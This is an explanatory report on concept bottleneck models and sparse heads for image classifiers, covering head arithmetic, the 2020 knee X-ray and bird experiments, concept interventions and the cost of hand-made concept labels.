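# Concept bottleneck models and sparse heads on learned features: label cost and explanations

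## Features, concept labels and the last layer of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as bird species or grades of arthritis. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts their internal numbers, using many example pictures, until most of their answers are right. To classify a picture, the trained network computes thousands of intermediate numbers that have no names, so a radiologist can learn little from them about why it graded a knee as severe.

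Concept bottleneck models and sparse heads are two remedies that focus on the last step of the computation. A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from properties that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur" or "yellow head". A sparse head computes its answer from a handful of the network's own unnamed numbers, and people work out afterwards what those numbers correspond to. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, over 80% of which dealt only with images.

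### Backbone and head

Much of this research uses ResNet-50, a network design that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network passes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels through a long series of layers. The final stage produces 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, and the network averages each grid into a single number. These 2,048 averages are called features. They are learned in training and have no names. The part of the network that turns the picture into features is called the backbone, and the last step of the network starts from those features.

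One layer remains, and it is the head. It turns the 2,048 features into 1,000 scores, one per class. For each class the head holds one weight per feature and one constant, the bias, so a class score S is

S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈f₂₀₄₈ + b

where f₁ is the value of the first feature on this picture (its activation) and w₁ is the weight that this class gives it. The product w₁f₁ is the feature's contribution to the class score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built a method on this sum. They left out the bias, which had little or no effect on accuracy, and the contributions then add up to the score with nothing left over. A last formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. It depends only on the differences between scores, so a feature that adds the same amount to every class changes nothing.

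In ResNet-50, the operation just before the averaging replaces every negative number with zero, so no feature is negative. The sign of a weight therefore determines whether a feature counts for or against a class.

In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, a widely used implementation, the head takes up one line. Its 2,048,000 weights and 1,000 biases make up about 8% of the network's 25.6 million adjustable numbers. Reading the head can show a person which features produced an answer, but not how the backbone, which holds the other 92%, computed those features.

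### Why a dense head is hard to read

Ordinary training produces a dense head, in which almost every weight is nonzero, so each ImageNet class depends on all 2,048 features. At one minute per feature, examining the contributions to a single prediction would take about 34 hours.

Length is only part of the difficulty. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) describes the features themselves as "mostly incomprehensible". This is unsurprising because training rewards only correct classification, so a network can learn any mixture of colour, texture and background that helps to separate the classes, whether or not people have a word for it.

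The features with the largest weights matter in a dense head, but looking only at them misses a good deal of what determines its decisions. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) tested this in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, using an ImageNet network that was 74.0% accurate with its dense head. Accuracy fell to 58.5% when the head used only the ten features with the largest weights, and to 55.2% when it used all the features except those ten.

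The result was worse for a text classifier that sorted sentences into positive and negative. Its accuracy was 91.5% with all features, 53.1% with only the top five, which is close to chance, and 91.3% with all features except those five. Studying the top five would therefore reveal almost nothing about how the head reached its answers.

Wong and colleagues also showed paid annotators five features that a dense head used for an undisclosed class, with their weights, and then three photographs. The annotators had to pick the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability for that class. They chose correctly in 35.6% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected from random guessing.

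A sparse head is a linear head in which nearly all weights are zero, so each class depends on only a few inputs. Refitting the head with a penalty on non-zero weights produces one. Wong and colleagues got down to about 20 features per class on ImageNet, and Norrenbrock and colleagues to an average of five. Norrenbrock and colleagues based their choice on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Miller's figure is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a measured limit on explanations, because he was not studying classifiers.

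### Concepts and concept labels

All the networks described so far learn from class labels. A class label records the correct class for one training picture, such as "yellow-headed blackbird" for a photograph of that bird. A concept is a property of the input that people can name and check, such as a yellow head. A concept label records whether, or how strongly, that property is present in one training example. Concept labels are collected in addition to class labels, and most image collections do not have them.

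The best-known image collection with concept labels is CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs. Caltech, which distributes it, lists 11,788 images of 200 species, each image with 312 yes-or-no attributes. According to the technical report *CUB 200 2011*, the attributes fall into 28 groups, most of them about the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird. Belly colour alone has 15 options. Each photograph therefore has one class label and 312 concept labels.

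Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used 112 of these attributes as concepts. Each training example consists of a picture, its concept values and its class. The model learns to predict the concepts from the picture and the species from the concepts. After training, it needs only the picture. For the birds, the step from concepts to species is a single linear layer, the same kind of head as in ResNet-50, but its input is the concept values instead of learned features.

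### One photograph and three heads

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. A classifier must distinguish two North American species. The male yellow-headed blackbird is black with a yellow head and white wing patches that stand out in flight, according to Audubon's *Yellow-headed Blackbird*. The male red-winged blackbird has a red shoulder patch bordered in yellow, according to the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Red-winged Blackbird Photo Gallery*. The photograph to be classified shows a male yellow-headed blackbird perched with its wings folded. The classifier's last layer has five inputs and no bias.

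In the first version the inputs are unnamed features and the head is dense.

| Input | Activation | Weight for yellow-headed | Contribution | Weight for red-winged | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Feature 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| Feature 3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.30 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Feature 4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Feature 5 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.30 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
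| Score | | | 1.20 | | 0.90 |

The yellow-headed blackbird scores 0.30 higher, which the softmax converts into a probability of 57%. The arithmetic is simple but easy to misread. Feature 1 contributes most to the winning score, but it adds nearly as much to the other species' score and so widens the gap by only 0.20. Feature 2 widens the gap by 0.90, and feature 3 narrows it by 0.70. A person can interpret the two scores, because they belong to named species, but can't learn anything about the bird from the activations and weights. This version needed only photographs with class labels.

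The second version is a concept bottleneck. Each activation is now the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a named property is present.

| Input | Activation | Weight for yellow-headed | Contribution | Weight for red-winged | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow head | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | −2.0 | −1.80 |
| White wing patch | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| Red shoulder patch | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
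| Black body | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Heavily streaked body | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Score | | | 2.80 | | −1.50 |

Here a person can understand every row. The yellow head is the main reason for the answer, and the black body, which males of both species have, makes no difference to it. A birdwatcher who compares the activations with the photograph will also find a mistake. The model gives the white patch an activation of 0.8, although the wings are folded and no patch is visible. She can correct this by setting the value to 0 and recomputing the scores, which is called an intervention. The scores become 2.00 and −1.10, and the answer does not change.

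The head in this table is as dense as the first one, with all ten weights non-zero. It is readable only because the concepts have names, and with the 112 concepts of the real bird model, the list of contributions gets long again. Using named concepts also meant that somebody had to supply five concept labels for every training photograph. For a training set of 6,000 photographs, that is 30,000 concept labels in addition to the 6,000 class labels.

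The third version uses the same backbone as the first, so its unnamed features have the same activations. Only the last layer's weights are new.

| Input | Activation | Weight for yellow-headed | Contribution | Weight for red-winged | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| Feature 3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
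| Feature 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 0.70 | | 0.15 |

The decision now depends on only two features. Their meaning is no clearer at first than in the first table, but there are few enough for a person to examine. She can collect the photographs on which feature 2 is highest and look for what they share. She can also see where in each photograph the feature is active, because each feature is the average of a grid of values laid over the image. Zhou and colleagues used these grids, weighted by the last layer, to mark the regions that contributed to a class score. If the photographs show yellow heads and the feature is active on the head, she can label feature 2 "yellow head".

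Her note may be wrong, because the feature could respond to any yellow patch, including the yellow border on a red-winged blackbird's shoulder. The note would then mislead on exactly the birds that the classifier has to separate. Intervention is also harder. She can set feature 2 to zero, but unlike the wing patch, it has no true value that she could read off the photograph. Training this version needed no data beyond the class labels, though it took some of her time afterwards.

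### Names before training and names after it

"Yellow head" therefore has a different role in the second and third versions. In the concept bottleneck, it is a target fixed before training, and the training procedure penalises the model whenever its estimate departs from the concept label. As a label for feature 2, it is a hypothesis about what the feature represents, and the feature was learned without it. Knab and colleagues call these two routes top-down and bottom-up. They distinguish semantics, the choice of concepts and their meaning, from grounding, the detection of those concepts in the data. In the top-down route, people settle the semantics before the model learns the grounding, while in the bottom-up route the patterns are learned first and people interpret them later.

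Koh and colleagues object to naming concepts after training because the network may never have learned the concept a person is looking for. A list fixed in advance, however, may omit something the task requires. Knab and colleagues point out that the model then either loses that information or passes it through the concept values in a hidden form, so that a value of 0.9 for "yellow head" also carries information about something else.

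Concept names are also easier to check in a concept bottleneck than in a sparse head. A concept bottleneck comes with concept labels, so its builders can set some aside and count how often the predicted concepts are right. A sparse head comes without these labels. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained without the bird attributes, then used them to test which learned features matched a human description, and several did. Concept labels may therefore still be needed to check the names, even when they aren't used in training.

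Many systems fall between these two. Some take the concept list from a language model and the concept labels from a model that matches images to phrases. Others put the head on the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the feature vector from a few active units out of many. For each system, we can ask who or what assigns meaning to the head's inputs (an expert, a crowd of paid annotators, another model, or a person who inspects the features after training). We can also ask how many labels and how much working time this takes, and how much accuracy on the task is lost.

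## The 2020 concept bottleneck model on knee X-rays and birds

Concept bottleneck models existed before they had that name. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues recognised faces using named attributes, and Lampert and colleagues identified animals in a similar way. Ordinary neural networks soon overtook these systems, and using named concepts seemed to reduce accuracy. In 2020, Koh and colleagues used knee X-rays and bird photographs to test whether it still did.

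### A network in two steps

The model has the form ŷ = f(g(x)), where x is the input image and g is a network that turns it into k numbers, one per concept. The function f computes the answer ŷ from those k numbers alone, so two X-rays with the same predicted concepts get the same grade even if the images differ.

Building a concept bottleneck model takes little engineering. Koh and colleagues started from an existing network, resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and added a loss term that trains each unit to match its concept.

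Because of this penalty, training needs triples (x, c, y), where x is the picture, c is the list of its k concept labels, and y is the correct answer. The concept labels appear only in the formulas that training minimises, so prediction needs only the picture.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from its label, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. Let L_C be the loss on one concept and L_Y the loss on the answer. The index i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts.

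Independent training fits the two functions separately:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

So f learns from the true concept labels, although in use it will receive the estimates of g, which contain mistakes.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and trains f on its output:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

This lets f adapt to g's errors. For example, if g often confuses two wing patterns, training can give both little weight.

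Joint training fits both functions at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

The loss on the answer now also affects g. Training can move a concept estimate away from its label wherever that improves the answer, which makes leakage possible.

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to answer errors. Suppose training could reach either of two settings, with invented numbers: setting A has an answer loss of 0.5 and a total concept loss of 10, and setting B has 0.8 and 4. With λ = 0.01, the sums are 0.60 for A and 0.84 for B, so training would select A, which has better answers but worse concepts. With λ = 1, the sums are 10.5 and 4.8, so training would select B. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a layer of k units, and as λ grows without limit, joint training becomes sequential training.

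Koh and colleagues tried several values and chose 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds, which gave the most accurate answers while concept accuracy stayed high. The two values are not comparable, because the X-ray models minimise squared errors on numerical grades and the bird models minimise a loss on probabilities.

### The two tasks

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of how severe the disease looks on an X-ray, here on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are five signs, each scored on the inner and outer sides of the knee: narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs on the thigh bone, bone spurs on the shin bone, hardening of the thigh bone,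 and hardening of the shin bone. Radiologists use such signs to assign the grade, so the concepts suit the task unusually well.

Koh and colleagues divided the data by patient, so that no one's knees appeared in both the training and test sets. They adapted ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for g and used a small three-layer network for f.

The bird task uses the 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes described in the previous section. It uses the same linear layer for f, while g is Inception-v3, another standard image network. Each X-ray has its own concept labels, whereas all birds of a species share one list. Koh and colleagues produced these shared lists by majority vote because the original annotations were noisy.

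### How much accuracy the bottleneck cost

The table gives the errors on test data. The X-ray errors are root mean square errors (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, and the grade error is in grade points. Koh and colleagues rescaled each X-ray concept to have a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always guessed the average would have a concept error of about 1. The bird errors are the percentages of species and concept predictions that were wrong.

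| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck models trained sequentially or jointly beat the ordinary network by more than the variation between training runs, and the independently trained model roughly matched it. On the birds, all three did worse than the ordinary network, the joint model by 2.4 percentage points and the other two by more than 6.

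Koh and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable overall, which is fair for the X-rays but generous for the birds. One of their baselines makes the bird result look worse. This network learned to predict the concepts as a side task but computed its answer directly from the image. It had the same concept labels as the bottlenecks, and its species error was 16.2%, the lowest of any model they tried. The labels therefore helped, but forcing the joint model's answer through 112 numbers raised its error by 3.7 points. On the X-rays, the same baseline's error was 0.425, about level with the bottlenecks.

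Users cannot correct the side-task network's answer by changing a predicted concept, because the network predicts its concepts and its answer on separate branches.

### Correcting a concept by hand

In a bottleneck, changing a concept alters the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist correcting the model, using the true concept values from the dataset as the corrections. The procedure for one X-ray is as follows.

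1. The function g predicts the ten concepts, and f computes a grade from them.
2. The simulated radiologist takes the first concept in a fixed order and replaces its predicted value with the true one.
3. The function f recomputes the grade from the edited list. The image network g does not run again.
4. The radiologist moves to the next concept, keeping the earlier corrections.

Koh and colleagues chose the order of corrections by correcting each concept alone on held-out X-rays and ranking the ten by how much this improved the predicted grade. Correcting the top two concepts cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either one alone, but no radiologist took part in the experiment.

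An intervention changes the model's value for a concept, not the knee itself. It can help even if the concept doesn't cause the disease. For example, if swelling only accompanies arthritis, correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade.

#### The percentile rule for birds

The bird models need an extra step because, in sequential and joint training, f receives each concept as a logit ℓ, an unbounded score that the formula 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) converts into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%, and certainty that a concept is present would require an infinite logit, so a user cannot just enter 1. Koh and colleagues instead use the logits that the model gave the concept on the training photographs. They enter the 95th percentile of those logits if the concept is truly present and the 5th if it is absent.

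Suppose the logits for "yellow head" have a 5th percentile of −6 and a 95th percentile of 3. The model gives a new photograph a logit of 1.2, or a probability of 77%. A birdwatcher who sees that the head is brown can change the logit to −6, which lowers the probability to 0.2%, and f then recomputes the species scores.

Koh and colleagues call the percentile rule ad hoc. It is weakest for rare concepts. Some of the 112 attributes belong to only 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs, so even if a model ranks every photograph correctly, the 95th percentile falls near the boundary between photographs with the attribute and those without it. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model that passes probabilities to f, so that a user can enter 0 or 1 directly. This model responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The percentile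 rule is still in use, for instance in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

#### When corrections help less, or do harm

Accurate answers before an intervention do not guarantee good answers after it. The independent X-ray model started slightly behind the other two but finished ahead of them once all ten concepts were correct, because its f was trained only on true concept values. In the other models, f was trained on estimates, so true values differ somewhat from its training inputs.

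Joint training can make this mismatch severe. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on the X-rays, the concept values no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after, and replacing them with the true values made the grades slightly worse. *SL-CBM* (2026) describes the same failure on the birds, where true concept values lowered the accuracy of two earlier models. Correcting the X-ray concepts also helped less when f was a single linear layer than when it had three layers, although the two versions had similar accuracy before the corrections. This difference remains unexplained, and it matters to anyone who wants a head simple enough to read.

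On the birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, so one question about wing colour settled every wing-colour attribute. They asked the questions in random order, and several groups had to be corrected before accuracy rose much. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that halving the species error took 43 single-attribute corrections in random order, but only 12 when the person began with the attributes whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, chose the next question for each picture by combining the model's uncertainty about the concept, the effect of the concept's value on the answer, and the cost of asking. They report gains of 5 to 10% over competing methods after five questions.

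The bird figures are also optimistic because all birds of a species share one concept list, so a complete and correct list identifies the species. Shin and colleagues reached zero error on the birds by correcting every concept. But on a set of skin photographs, the error was still about 29% after every concept was set to its true value.

Hidden concepts pose a separate problem, because a person cannot judge the wing colour of a bird whose wings are out of sight. Koh and colleagues entered 0 for such attributes, according to their appendix. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs where the model had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the species error rose to more than seven times its starting value. Entering 0 for a black wing that is merely hidden gives the head a false input, so it is safer to leave the model's prediction for that concept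 unchanged.

All these experiments also assume that the person never makes mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) drops this assumption in a synthetic robot classification task. A concept bottleneck model scored 83.9% without help. Correcting all concepts raised this to 97.3% when the answers were perfect, but to only 90.6%, half the gain, when they came from an expert, and to 87.5% when they came from a language model.

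### Looking for the concepts in an ordinary network

Koh and colleagues used linear probes to test whether an ordinary network already contains the concepts, which would make it unnecessary to train them in. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a trained network's internal numbers, with the weights fitted to predict one concept while the network stays unchanged. They fitted one probe per concept, and on the X-rays they tried several layers and kept the best.

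The probes recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottlenecks predicted them. On the X-rays, the concept error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottlenecks, and the average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72 against 0.84. On the birds, the probes got 9% of the concept values wrong against 3%, or about ten attributes per photograph instead of four. The probes also had a lower F1 score, 0.77 against 0.92, which gives no credit for correctly predicting that a bird lacks an attribute. A self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts without labels and is meant to make them interpretable, did no better than the probes on the X-rays, with an error of 0.68.

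Koh and colleagues infer that when practitioners already know which concepts they use, it is better to train the model on them than to hope to find them afterwards. They add that even if a probe accurately shows that a network's activations carry information about a narrow joint space, it gives no clear way to change that one concept and see whether the grade changes.

This result matters for sparse heads because a single learned feature is the simplest weighted sum. If the best weighted sum matches "bone spur" poorly, no single feature is likely to match it well. But the result covers only concepts that experts had listed in advance, and a network may have learned other properties that people could recognise and name once they saw them. The probes were also linear, so they would miss concepts that the network represents nonlinearly. They needed the same concept labels as the bottleneck,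 so probing saves no annotation.

### Birds on the wrong background

A classifier can reach the right answer for a bad reason, such as recognising a duck by the water around it. Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test for this. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds, so robins might appear on a grassy plain instead.

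| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.7% | – |
| Joint | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The bottlenecks made fewer mistakes because different species share concepts. In training, the background predicts the species perfectly, but it predicts "black wing" much less well because many species in many places have black wings. Training g on that concept therefore makes it less likely to rely on the background. The protection is only partial, since the joint model still misclassified nearly half the birds, compared with a fifth in the original photographs, and the concept errors roughly doubled.

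Koh and colleagues warn that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to bring the same benefit. If the list includes irrelevant properties, the head can rely on them. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A linear bottleneck used 13 concepts that were plainly irrelevant to the classes in question, and setting their contributions to zero reduced its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%.

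Later methods have improved on the 2020 result. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports an error of 41.6% on TravelingBirds, using a model that also learns how concepts depend on one another and on the species. Methods that don't use concept labels can also help with misleading backgrounds. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) used only class labels to train networks to mask out parts of their own feature grids. They report better accuracy on data of this kind than the same networks achieved without the masks.

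### Fewer X-rays, more labels on each

Concept labels can also reduce the number of training images a model needs. When Koh and colleagues retrained the models on random subsets of the X-rays, the sequential bottleneck needed only about 25% of the data to match the ordinary network trained on all of it. There was no comparable reduction for the birds, though the joint bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network when photographs were scarce.

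Each X-ray saved requires about 3.3 concept labels. The full training and validation data hold 25,049 X-rays. A quarter of them is about 6,260, and ten concept labels on each make 62,600 labels, which replace about 18,800 further X-rays and their grades. The exchange saves money if one more graded X-ray costs more than 3.3 concept labels. Koh and colleagues expect this to hold in parts of medicine, where a new example may require an invasive or expensive procedure, while a doctor already looking at the picture can add a few labels cheaply.

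They also derived a formula for when a bottleneck should learn faster. It applies to a simplified problem in which every relation is linear. The input x has d independent, normally distributed components. Each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of these components plus random noise with variance σ_C², and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n grows, the excess errors of an independent bottleneck and of an ordinary regression from x to y satisfy

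excess error of bottleneck / excess error of ordinary model ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 1,000 input components, 10 concepts, an answer noise variance of 1 and a concept noise variance of 0.1, the bound is (0.01 × 1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.1) = 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the ordinary model's excess error. Both excess errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the ordinary model would need about ten times as many examples to match it. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, with both variances at 1, the bound rises to 0.505 and most of the advantage is lost.

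The intuition is that clean concept labels make it easier to learn how the answer depends on the input. An ordinary model estimates 1,000 weights from noisy answers, while the bottleneck model estimates only ten weights from them and uses the cleaner concept labels to estimate the many weights from input to concepts.

Two assumptions in the derivation favour the bottleneck. The bottleneck gets two separate sets of n examples, one for each step, while the ordinary model gets one set. More importantly, the concepts in this simplified problem contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the answer. If a real concept list omits something useful, the bound no longer applies, and more data will not make up for the omission.

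### What later bottlenecks have changed

The 2020 accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, although accuracy on birds has not risen steadily since. The original joint model identified 80.1% of the birds correctly. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained a joint model on the same 112 attributes with the smaller ResNet-18 and got 72.6%. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, report 67.4% for a version that passes only yes-or-no concept values to the head. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 76.5%, and 83.2% after interventions. These models differ in backbone, training and bottleneck design, so the figures do not rank the designs. The larger change is in scale, as the multimodal model reaches 81.7% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, while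 the 2020 experiments covered at most 200 bird species.

The original model treats each concept separately, so correcting the wing color to black does not change its estimate of the back color. Hoffmann and colleagues extended a trained bottleneck with a small module that estimates how the concepts vary together, so one correction also updates the related estimates. Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the bottleneck. Accuracy rose by one percentage point before any correction and improved faster than the original's as more corrections were made.

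Other designs address incomplete concept lists by letting extra information reach the final prediction. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept by a vector instead of one number, and the vector can carry details that the concept's name does not cover. Saralajew and colleagues measured 76.9% accuracy for this design on the birds, 4.3 points above the joint bottleneck with the same backbone.

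The extra channel weakens the control a bottleneck was meant to provide. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random noise to bird photographs and then corrected the concepts. In the 2020 design, each correction overwrites a number with a fixed value, so correcting every concept removes all the noise from the head's input, and accuracy was the same as on clean photographs. The concept embedding model remained clearly less accurate on the noisy photographs even after every correction, because its vectors still carried information from the damaged image. The researchers propose shrinking the extra information for a concept as the model's uncertainty about that concept grows. The head can then use details missing from the concept list when a photograph is clear, but works mainly from the named concepts when it is degraded.

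## The hand-made concept labels and what they cost

*Measuring What Matters* describes the shortage of datasets with concept labels as the biggest barrier to using concept bottlenecks in practice. These datasets are scarce because labeling them is expensive, since a task with m concepts takes m times as much annotation.

The same work surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 of them used the bird photographs. The next most used collection, a set of animal pictures called AwA2, appeared in 22. Much of the evidence about concept bottlenecks therefore depends on a single set of labels.

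### Counting the entries

The table gives the number of images multiplied by the number of concepts for four collections in that survey. Two of them are new to this report. SkinCon is a set of skin disease photographs that Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues labelled with clinical terms such as "plaque" and "ulcer" (*SkinCon*, 2023). CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital.

| Collection | Images | Concepts | Entries | Source of the labels | Papers using it |
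|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 11,788 | 312 | 3,677,856 | Crowd workers | 72 |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 14 | 3,140,424 | Software reading radiologists' reports | 7 |
| Knee X-rays | 36,369 | 10 | 363,690 | Radiologists | 6 |
| SkinCon | 3,230 | 48 | 155,040 | One dermatologist | 15 |

These totals overstate the work, because one answer from an annotator often fills several entries. The 312 bird attributes are the possible answers to 28 questions, so labeling the whole collection took about 330,000 questions. If each question took ten seconds, that is roughly 920 hours. Asking about every attribute separately at the same speed would take more than 10,000 hours.

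SkinCon's labeller, a dermatologist, ticked the terms that applied to each photograph. A random tenth of the main collection, 323 photographs, had 1,082 ticks, or about 3.3 per photograph. If the rest are similar, about 10,800 of the 155,040 entries are ticks and the other 93% are empty boxes. Ticking terms is much less work than answering 48 separate questions for each photograph, but an empty box can mean either that the dermatologist looked for a sign and didn't find it or that she never considered it.

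### Crowd workers, specialists and software

In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues took their list of bird attributes from an online tool for identifying species. They hired workers to label the photographs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Five workers marked the position of each body part in every photograph, but according to Koh and colleagues, each attribute label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert.

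Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels are more open to error and personal judgement than species names. They plot how long workers took to mark each body part, but do not report the time or price of the attribute questions.

A cost estimate in *COCO Attributes*, a project that labelled people, animals and objects in everyday photographs, assumes about 200 attributes, 180,000 objects and 50 images per paid task. If each task covers one attribute, that makes 36 million judgements in 720,000 tasks, and every ten cents paid per task adds $72,000 to the cost.

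Specialists cost more per hour but need less instruction. Dermatologists learn a standard vocabulary for describing skin, so Daneshjou and colleagues did not have to write detailed definitions for their labeller, who had six years of experience. Assuming one minute per photograph, a dermatologist would need 54 hours to label the main collection.

A second dermatologist reviewed the concepts the first had ticked on the 323 photographs and agreed with 97.6% of the ticks. The review left out unticked concepts, so it could not reveal any the first dermatologist had missed.

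Two other dermatologists then labelled 956 photographs from scratch, including 656 from a second collection, and their labels matched the originals 94% of the time. If this figure counts matching empty boxes, it is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because only 3.3 of the 48 boxes are ticked on average, and someone who ticked nothing would match about 93% of the entries.

Koh and colleagues reused knee X-ray readings that radiologists had made for the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Two radiologists assessed the arthritis grade and the narrowing of the joint space, and a third settled certain disagreements. Only one reader assessed the other eight of the ten concepts, so most of the concept labels have a weaker basis than the grade they are supposed to explain.

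A third way to get concept labels, used for chest X-rays, is to extract them from radiologists' reports. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) used CheXpert and a similar collection from a Boston hospital, both with 14 yes-or-no attributes obtained this way. Because the radiologists had already written the reports, labeling another 100,000 images costs very little once the extraction software exists. But the software can recover only what the radiologist chose to write down, so if a report doesn't mention a fracture, the label is missing.

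### One concept list per species

Koh and colleagues made the shared bird lists by majority vote on each attribute. If more than half of a species' photographs had the attribute, they recorded it as present for every photograph of that species, and otherwise as absent. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least 10 species. This reduced the 3.7 million entries to a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, or 22,400 entries.

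Voting removes careless mistakes. Most species have about 60 photographs. If workers gave a wrong answer for one photograph in five, independently of each other, the majority would be wrong less than once in a million votes.

Majority voting does not resolve disagreements about words. Koh and colleagues mention that some workers called a belly red while others called it rufous (reddish-brown). If 45% of the workers choose red for a species and 40% choose rufous, neither colour passes 50%, so the table records no belly colour for that species.

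The vote also relies on the assumption that all birds of a species look alike in every photograph. Koh and colleagues accept this as mostly true, with exceptions for hidden body parts and for differences between sexes and ages. For example, a female red-winged blackbird is brown and streaked. If most photographs of the species show males, the table lists her as having a black body and a red shoulder patch, and training penalises the model for predicting her plumage correctly.

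Measured concept accuracy has the same flaw. If a yellow-headed blackbird's folded wings hide its white wing patch, a model that reports the patch is still scored as correct, because the species has one.

Labeling could take less work if someone with a field guide filled in the table's 22,400 entries directly. Each new photograph would then need only its species name. This works only when all images in a class share the same concept labels. Two knees with the same arthritis grade can show different signs, so each X-ray needs its own labels.

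### Missing and subjective labels

*Measuring What Matters* also lists defects in the ten most widely used collections. Eight have subjective concepts, six have noisy labels and five are missing labels.

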